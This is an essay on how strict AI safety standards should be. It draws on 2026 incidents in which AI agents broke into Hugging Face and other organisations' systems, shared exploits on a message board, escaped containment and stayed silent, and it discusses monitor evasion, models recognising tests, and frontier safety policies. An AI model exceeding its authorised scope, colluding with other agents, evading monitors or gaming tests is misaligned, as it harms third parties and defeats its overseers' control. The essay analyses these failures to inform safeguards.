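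Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That is fair for the first steps, since a human tester told by their employer that everything was simulated might well have attacked the same systems. It doesn't excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing after it knew that the systems were real. Anthropic also admits that a person would probably have realised the exercise had become real after doing as much as Mythos 5 did to publish its software, which included trying several times to get money for a phone number. The newest of the three models behaved best, but three incidents in different tests are too few to establish a trend.

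The company stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs, and contacted the organisations four days later. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later review brought the total to four incidents, all in tests from the same partner.

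An OpenAI agent bypassed controls on an Australian website for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign that the agent accessed patient records. According to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, OpenAI apologised in September because its agents had accessed four Australian government websites and written files inside the Medicare system.

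The Indian cases were worse in one respect, because the agents read personal data. On 15 October Cert-In, the government's computer emergency team, announced that several AI developers had reported agents exceeding their tasks and entering Indian organisations' live systems. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of the organisations had detected this. In The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, a government official named OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers and called the damage relatively limited.

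There are probably more cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an autonomous agent that tried to obtain cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained credentials at two other companies. An attack like this is evidence of misconduct by the agent itself only if nobody told it to attack.

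### How often agents overstep in tests

In 122 runs of its cyber tests, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the agents' instructions. All of them occurred in 10 runs, or about 8% of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Nineteen actions scattered at random would have affected about 18 runs, so an agent that overstepped once seems to have been more likely to do it again in the same run.

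In September, AISI reported on a test of GPT-6 Astra before its release. The test was fully simulated, so no real system was at risk. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The newer model therefore overstepped more than four times as often, whereas Anthropic's newest model had behaved better than its older ones.

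These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking, switched off. The agents were also doing security work that involved attacking something, whereas an agent that answers support tickets seldom has a reason or an opportunity to attack a software supplier. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

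Even a very low attack rate can add up, though. Suppose an agent faces a comparable situation in one task in 100,000, and attacks in 29.2% of those cases without safeguards and a hundred times less often with them. With safeguards, it would carry out an attack about three times in 100 million tasks. Ten million copies each doing ten tasks a day would therefore carry out about three attacks a day. This is only an illustration, because the frequency of such situations is invented and the hundredfold reduction comes from a different test.

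### Comparing the agents with people

The closest human counterpart is a penetration tester, someone a company pays to attack its systems within an agreed scope. A fair comparison would need figures on how often testers go beyond that scope, preferably when their task is impossible. No available figures on testers or other staff seem suitable. Verizon's figure for breaches in which people played a part doesn't help, because it includes employees who were tricked and leaves out everyone who had access and behaved well.

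Human misconduct is also harder to count than misconduct by AI agents. An employer usually hears about it when a colleague reports it or something breaks, but an AI developer can search the record of everything an agent did and much of its reasoning. Comparing known cases would therefore make people look better than they are.

The agents' own rate depends heavily on which agents one counts. For Hugging Face, METR gives figures for three groups.

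| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All those in the tests (tens of thousands) | At most about 3.5% |
| Those that used the message board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Those on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and still active (533) | More than 90% |

In the first share, agents that never saw the message board count as having resisted it. The last share covers agents that had already spent hours among others that were cheating. Nearly all of the 700 attackers were copies of one model reading the same messages, so the episode was closer to one correlated failure than to 700 independent ones.

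Even without reliable rates, we can compare the agents' behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done. A human tester who broke into an unrelated company to find out how an exercise was marked, knowing that this was out of scope, would have no defence. The Hugging Face agents and Opus 4.7 both fall short of the reasonable-person standard. Anthropic's research model comes closer to meeting it because it stopped, although Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

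What seems least human is that nobody reported the attack. Suppose that 700 employees were breaking into another company, and each independently had just a 1% chance of telling someone in authority. The chance that all of them would keep quiet is

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. People in groups also influence each other, so the real chance of silence would be higher, but a conspiracy of that size would be hard to keep secret. Companies rely on this when they give many employees sensitive access. Copies of one model may not provide the same protection.

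The agents had some excuses. A few wrote that they had nobody to report to, whereas an employee would have known whom to call. Their training had taught them to work with other agents in some settings, and OpenAI had given them no safe way to abandon a task. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. People with impossible targets sometimes cheat too. But under the human-level standard, an agent must be as safe as a person suited to the job, and a company would not keep a tester who reacted to a broken exercise this way.

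### Whether the failures led to corrections

Supporters of the human-level standard predict that failures will come early, do limited damage and lead to corrections, and much of this happened in these incidents. The reported harm was mostly stolen credentials, limited exposure of data and a lot of cleanup, which companies already know how to handle. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Both companies paused work, which set them back somewhat, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

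The corrections were less convincing. The repair of early July lasted about a day. In September, less than a month after OpenAI had set out its new controls, another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days. The new controls may have helped, since the September escape was much smaller than the July breach, but it was the same kind of failure.

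Detection often depended on the developers. Hugging Face caught its intruders, and the public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package, but most of the other organisations seem to have learned of the intrusions from the companies responsible, sometimes months later. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A less candid developer might not have disclosed the intrusions, and courts and security teams can't keep harm tolerable if they don't know about it.

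Weak security at the organisations also made the intrusions easier. In the Indian cases, the agents mostly used access that someone had left exposed, including plain-text passwords. Cert-In found that AI exploited such ordinary weaknesses faster, more thoroughly and on a larger scale than human attackers. That undermines Odlyzko's assumption that attackers have limited time.

The harm may also have been limited more by the agents' goals than by what they were able to do. They had administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines, but were looking for clues about a test. One agent found that it could delete or restart the machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, though it kept using the stolen access. With the same access and a destructive aim, the agents could have done far more damage, so the fact that the July breach was survivable is weak evidence of what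 would happen if a model with worse aims got as far.

Those who favour strict guarantees can also point out that the agents behaved like adversaries. They searched for gaps in OpenAI's containment, used them and told each other what they had found, although they had no apparent wish to harm people. A barrier that holds only against accidents would not have stopped them. But a strict guarantee may not have been the only solution, since monitoring and a way to give up on impossible tasks might have prevented the breach.

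OpenAI tested its rebuilt defences by having teams of its own agents attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents still found ways to escape their machines, reach the internet and communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, so its protection now depends partly on noticing an escape in time. But on 22 October METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

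## When the standard should rise

While OpenAI was rebuilding its defences after the Hugging Face breach, it had to decide whether its next model, Astra, was too good at hacking for the company's existing safeguards. OpenAI's rules base the strength of a model's safeguards on what the model can do. This is a middle position, in which the human-level standard is enough until an AI acquires dangerous abilities that the developer has named in advance.

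If stricter safeguards are required only once a model has certain abilities, developers don't have to spend years securing an agent that can barely write a working script. But this works only if they name the right abilities, notice when a model has acquired them, and have the safeguards ready by then.

### What the thresholds trigger

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

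OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

In early August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. In tests led by experts, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several unknown flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical,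 about seven months after it first treated a model as High.

OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of known tricks for getting forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have an almost 60% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Filters and monitors might then stop the attacker, so the whole system is harder to misuse than this figure suggests. But the evidence comes from tests and searches for failures, which fall well short of a security guarantee.

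It is also unclear how much evidence OpenAI's rules demand. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the planned safeguards against misuse were sensible, but that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Engineering standards settle this question for makers of car electronics and aircraft software. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such standard and have to decide for themselves.

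The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. For each, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what the company thinks every leading developer should be able to show.

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans | What every leading developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or improve them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
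| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage important work that people trust it with | Report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | The AI will not carry out sabotage that lastingly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Research stronger security, log all important development work, test alignment systematically and publish reports for outside review | Leading states, the company's own staff and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the model |

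The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for several kinds of misuse, for automating AI research, and for reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. It also recommends how well the company should protect the weights of models that reach some of these levels.

These policies put only part of the middle position into practice. They cover only catastrophes, so they don't settle how careful an agent must be with a customer's database. Above the thresholds, they call for strong arguments and adequate safeguards, which is stricter than the human-level standard but not a guarantee.

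### From "it cannot" to "it will not"

The strong arguments Anthropic asks for are safety cases, and the kind a developer can make depends on how capable the AI is. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds in *Safety Cases*, in roughly the order they expect developers to need them.

An *inability* argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A red team lists ways an AI could cause one and designs easier tasks that any AI capable of causing a catastrophe should manage. The developer then shows that the AI fails these tasks, even after being trained on them. A *control* argument is that the AI could cause a catastrophe without restrictions, but the existing ones prevent it. For this argument, the red team assumes that the AI or its user will try the best strategy available. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the AI could get past the restrictions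 but reliably behaves as intended. If AI becomes too complicated for people to judge, they may have to rely on *deference* to AI advisers that have earned trust.

Clymer and colleagues count a safety case as successful if it keeps the probability of catastrophe over a stated period of use below some limit, and they give 0.1% as an example. One can break that probability into three parts:

risk = chance that the AI is able × chance that it tries, if able × chance that the controls fail, if it tries

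"Tries" includes attempts on behalf of a malicious user. The figures below are invented, but each row comes to 0.1%.

| Situation | Able | Tries | Controls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly too weak | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Possibly strong enough | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Certainly strong enough, but well contained | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Able to defeat any available control | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |

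In the top row, the developer can assume the worst about the AI's motives and the controls, because 99.9% confidence that the AI lacks the ability is enough. That confidence is hard to reach, but tests can provide much of the evidence while the AI is failing easy tasks. In the bottom row, the developer needs the same confidence that the AI will never try, but cannot observe its motives directly.

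In the middle rows, no single part has to be nearly perfect, so they look easier. But the 1% in the third row has to hold for the AI's best attempt, not just on average.

Trustworthiness is also hard to establish by testing because some inputs are too rare to come up in tests but do come up in use. Users may also collectively put far more effort into finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions) than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues discuss two ways around these problems, both of which they think will probably require fundamental research advances. Developers could show that the AI is not just pretending to be well behaved until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, or they could find out from its internal workings whether it believes its actions are harmless.

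Even 0.1% may be too high a limit. If developers released 50 systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.

Anthropic's policy follows a similar order. While the danger is merely plausible, the developer can argue that the AI won't commit sabotage based mostly on what it is unable to do. Later, the developer has to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the AI isn't inclined to deceive people. Once AI does much of the research behind the safety case, Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence, because the AI might have manipulated the results.

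OpenAI makes part of this change during the life of every model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. It relies more on alignment, along with controls on the surrounding system, as the model gains access to staff computers and then to customers. This order makes sense because an agent can't be very useful in full isolation. But it means the company depends more on the argument that the model is aligned, which is the hardest one to prove, just as more copies of the model get more access.

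### No single moment

AI's abilities are uneven, so those who hold the middle position cannot simply wait for AI to become "superhuman" before raising the standard. Setting a separate threshold for each danger is a good response.

Developers don't agree on which dangers need a threshold, though. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model for its hacking ability, a rating that can trigger the company's strictest safeguards, but hacking is not among the four dangers for which Anthropic sets thresholds. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had only listed hacking as an ability under active assessment, and removed that listing in February 2026 without giving a reason. They suggest Anthropic may have concluded that hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

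A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. The critic of OpenAI's rules objected that AI had to automate attacks to reach the High level for hacking, although it might make human hackers far more effective before then. Under the middle position, the standard should rise with the harm the AI makes possible, whether or not a person is involved.

Abilities can also be dangerous in combination. Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires only moderate skill at acting independently and deceiving people, but the AI must also have extensive access to sensitive assets, and people must rely on it heavily. The same model could therefore be below the threshold at a small firm and above it inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successor is trained. This seems better than a threshold based on ability alone, and it could also take into account the number of copies. Ten million copies that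 share a flaw may need stricter safeguards than a thousand, even though their ability is identical.

### When the measurements stop working

A threshold is useful only if developers can tell when a model has crossed it. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours. Developers can tell from that result that the model is very capable, but not whether it can manage two days' work or two weeks'.

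This kind of error matters more when progress is fast. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, an estimate that is too low by a factor of four puts the developer eight months behind.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own tests. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). An earlier version of its policy required a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped that requirement in 2024 because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large the margin should be.

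Models may also become better at detecting and manipulating tests, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests of whether it will attack its surroundings. By the rule of three, one could put its rate of attack below 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of the tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised them all, the tests are no evidence of how it behaves unobserved.

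This makes some of the most encouraging results for Astra hard to interpret. OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, with tempting opportunities to attack nearby systems instead of solving the task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of tests. That difference is too large to be luck, and Astra may well be better behaved. But the tests closely resembled the year's most publicised AI incident and came after it, so Astra's good behaviour may not carry over to situations that look different. Its simulated supply-chain attacks in AISI's later test suggest that the good behaviour did not fully carry over.

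Developers may also have reasons to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's old policy required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, at higher levels. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed the policy partly because this gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached those levels. Developers can also change thresholds as models approach them. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for an AI that could copy itself and survive on its own into a checkpoint for further tests, because it no longer thought those abilities required its next level of protection. That may have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule was inconvenient.

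Developers can solve part of the measurement problem by shifting the burden of proof. OpenAI began applying its strictest security rules to Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding. Anthropic similarly promised sabotage risk reports for all its most capable models, so that it would not have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold. If the standard rises whenever a developer can't show that a model is below the threshold, worse tests lead to more caution. Some models will get safeguards they don't need, which is expensive but easier to correct than failing to protect a model that needs them.

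### Safeguards that take years

Even a perfect measurement would come too late if safeguards took longer to build than the AI took to become dangerous. Protecting model weights is the clearest example. A thief with the weights can run the AI without its developer's monitors, permissions or off switch, so any safety case that relies on control fails.

Jeffrey Ladish describes RAND's five levels of security in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on security at Anthropic.

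| Security level | Whom it should keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attempts |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as most ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| 3 | Skilled groups with decent resources but no state behind them |
| 4 | States making a moderate effort, or for which the company is a low priority |
| 5 | The most capable states, when they badly want the weights |

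Ladish's example of the attackers that level 3 should stop was Lapsus$, a loosely organised group, some of them probably teenagers, who stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft. He guessed that most AI companies were then between levels 2 and 3. He thought they needed level 5, because leading states would probably make leading AI companies a priority target. Good training would not solve the problem, since his group had removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars.

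Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level 4 for AI that can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research. Level 5 is much further away. Ladish said RAND's work suggested that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, though he was not sure this was right. He guessed that reaching level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has claimed that level 5 is not currently possible. Ladish's guess about the companies is now old, and some have surely improved their security since, but nothing suggests that the research needed for level 5 would now take only a year.

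Suppose a developer needs some safeguard by the time AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

| Time needed to build the safeguard | Growth in task length meanwhile | Task length when work has to start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 84 hours |
| 1 year | 8 times | 21 hours |
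| 2 years | 64 times | 2.6 hours |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | 18 seconds |

For slow safeguards, developers have to forecast when they will need them and work backwards. No sensible threshold would require a company to start building defences against the world's best spies when an AI can do only 18 seconds of work. Even a safeguard that takes a year has to start at 21 hours, which is already beyond what METR can measure reliably. If the trend slows to seven months per doubling, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, the five-year safeguard would still have to start at about 26 minutes, long before anyone would call the AI dangerous.

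OpenAI's rule for Critical models has a similar problem. It requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI can't test a model until the model is at least partly trained. By the time tests show that a model is Critical, some of the development that needed safeguards has already happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to safer systems. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping, but a company under more pressure might have carried on.

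### How long the human-level stage may last

If AI stayed near human level for 20 years, developers could build most safeguards as the need became clear. The MIRI writers think AI will pass through this stage too quickly for anyone to rely on it. They see no reason for software to stop at human ability, since it can run faster than a brain, work in many copies and help to design its successor. If they are right, the middle position requires the same standard as the strict one, because a higher standard that will be needed within months should already be in force.

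Much depends on whether AI research becomes self-sustaining, so that each generation of AI brings the next one sooner. Suppose that a new generation now takes six months. Each one is 1.5 times as hard to develop as the last, but AI's help makes research twice as fast. The next generation then takes 1.5/2, or 75%, as long as the previous one:

6 + 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.5 + … = 6/(1 − 0.75) = 24 months

On this simple model, ten generations would take less than 23 months instead of 60, and later ones would come even faster until something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed them. But if AI's help speeds up research by a factor of only 1.3 per generation, each generation takes about 15% longer than the last and progress slows. A modest difference in how much AI helps therefore determines whether this stage lasts a year or two or much longer.

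So far, the evidence suggests that AI speeds up research but that the acceleration is not self-sustaining. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the best score on the Capabilities Index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stayed close to its earlier trend. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, but people had to intervene in more than half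 of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

The stage could be short even if progress looks steady at first. AI's help could be growing while other sources of progress run out, and progress could then speed up once AI does most of the work. Anthropic changed its policy in July to deal with this case. It does not consider its threshold for automated research crossed if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. AI could cross the threshold by doubling the overall rate of progress in a way that makes further acceleration likely. At that rate, developers who normally increased their effective computing scale ninefold in a year would increase it 81-fold. By then, they would have little time left to start any work that takes a year.

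The evidence counts against treating the human-level stage as already over, but it does not justify a plan that depends on that stage lasting five years. Shah expected it to last years and Christiano thinks it may last months, so a developer who isn't sure who is right has to prepare for both.

### What to start early and what can wait

Developers should start early on any safeguard that takes longer to build than the warning time they can expect. Security for model weights is one such safeguard. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched "moonshot" projects that aim for unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. Even if five years is the right estimate for reaching level 5 and the projects cover everything needed, they would finish in 2031. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about three years earlier.

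Isolated training systems, monitoring and the means to shut down agents must also be in place before a dangerous model exists, because the model might cause harm during training. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and says that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These precautions would be worth having even if AI never became much more capable, since they would have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

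Research on whether an AI's motives are trustworthy should begin early because nobody knows how long it will take. Developers can rely on control arguments in the meantime, but these become weaker as AI gets better at evading controls. Work on tests of longer tasks should also start early. So should work on establishing independent reviewers, because Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist for the kind of outside review it wants.

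Filters and refusals can mostly wait until a developer knows what a particular model can do. OpenAI could adjust them within weeks, and a filter designed two years ahead would probably target the wrong attacks. Detailed lists of safeguards for distant levels of ability can also wait. Anthropic gave them up because it found them too rigid. Proofs that an agent will behave well in all everyday situations can wait too, because nobody knows how to produce them. An agent that answers support tickets with narrow permissions doesn't need such a proof, provided that it would be survivable if all its copies failed at once.

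## Standards that follow common practice or competitors

Starting safeguards early takes money and time that a less careful competitor can spend on building a better model. Developers therefore sometimes argue that they may be less strict as long as others are lax. They may mean that one careful developer achieves little on its own, or that it is unfair to make one company bear costs its competitors avoid. They may also mean that common practice defines what is reasonable, so a company that does what everyone else does can't be careless.

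### What one careful developer achieves

Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance per year of a serious breach, such as the theft of a dangerous model, and that the breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach in a year is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If one developer cuts its own chance to 1%, the total falls to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or about 35%.

| Developers that have cut their chance to 1% | Chance of at least one breach | Reduction from the last developer to do so |
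|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | – |
| 1 | 35.0% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 28.6% | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 21.4% | 7.1 points |
| 4 | 13.5% | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 4.9% | 8.6 points |

A single careful developer removes about a seventh of the risk, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the risk in place. Each developer's care reduces the risk more when the others are careful too, because another developer's breach is then less likely to cause the damage anyway.

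The table counts only whether there is a breach, so it treats a second breach as harmless. That is roughly right for stolen models, because once thieves have copied and shared one dangerous model, a second one like it adds little harm. But it is wrong for most everyday harm, such as when each breach exposes a different set of customers. The relevant measure is then the expected number of breaches. One developer's care lowers that number from 0.5 to 0.41 a year, and this reduction of 0.09 is the same however careless the other developers are.

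An argument from marginal risk is therefore strongest when someone could do the same harm with another company's product, since a criminal refused by one chatbot may try another. The argument is much weaker when the developer's own agents cause the harm. Other companies' agents were also breaking into systems that summer, but that did not make Hugging Face any better off.

### The weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a type of shared protection that depends entirely on whoever contributes least. He imagined a low, round island where each landowner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone, so the height of that dike determines how well the whole island is protected.

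Suppose that five owners each gain $10,000 from every metre of protection, up to three metres, and that every metre of dike costs its owner $6,000. If all of them build to three metres, each gains $12,000 overall, and none has reason to build lower, since leaving off a metre would save $6,000 but lose $10,000. But if one owner stops at one metre, building higher gives the others no extra protection, so they do best to stop there too. The owners could therefore settle on three metres or on no dike at all, because in either case no owner would gain by changing height alone.

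The owners only need to be confident that the others will build, without having to force them, and an agreement with a way to inspect the dikes may be enough. Small groups can sometimes manage without an agreement. In experiments that John Van Huyck and colleagues published in 1990, each player chose a level of effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depended partly on the lowest choice in the group. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice soon fell to 1, but most pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7.

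A thief who wants a dangerous model will look for the developer that protects one least, much as floodwater enters an island at its lowest dike. The comparison is imperfect because models differ in capability. If the best-protected developer also has by far the most capable model, its security matters more than the others'. Safety research is different because a technique that anyone can copy helps everyone, even if only one developer looked for it.

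An agreement is harder to keep when each company would prefer to be careless while the others are careful. Suppose each of five developers can spend $3 million a year on care, which saves all five $1 million each, for example by preventing scandals that would hurt the whole industry. A developer deciding alone does nothing, because it would spend $3 million to save itself $1 million. If all five take care, each spends $3 million and saves $5 million. But any of them could then gain another $2 million by quietly stopping, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties.

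Even an enforceable agreement among developers may be too weak if most of the harm falls on other people. If a metre of dike is worth only $5,000 to each owner but $100,000 to tenants living inland, the owners will agree to build nothing. AI developers are in a similar position, because a company that chooses the level of security spending best for itself largely leaves out other people's losses. In that case, someone has to represent those people, usually a government.

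Agreements between competitors also carry legal risk. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four American consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that they agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that coordinating on the pace of AI would require an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for one.

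### What the companies' policies allow

Anthropic used to promise caution regardless of what its competitors did. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

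In its current policy, Anthropic gives a reason much like Hirshleifer's, arguing that society's risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

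A variation on the five-developer example shows how this could happen. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the overall chance of a breach falls from 41% to 34%. But the other four might take over its customers and become more careless as they grow. If each one's chance of a breach rises from 10% to 12%, the overall chance rises to 40%, and at 13% each it is 43%, higher than before the pause. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. The argument also applies much less to precautions that let a company stay in business, such as monitoring its agents or narrowing their permissions, than it does to pausing.

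Anthropic's policy still contains commitments that depend on competitors. The first two in the table below apply only to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, but the third is not limited to them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
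| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table includes no commitment to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table does not cover, but it does not commit to doing so. A close race with a careless competitor may also be the most likely case. If four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could. Anthropic would also need strong evidence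 that they could, and companies keep much of this evidence secret.

The commitments about highly capable models may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a bot, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. If a highly capable model is close, Anthropic's duty to delay depends largely on how far behind it believes its competitors are.

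The policy limits arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic relies on one to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

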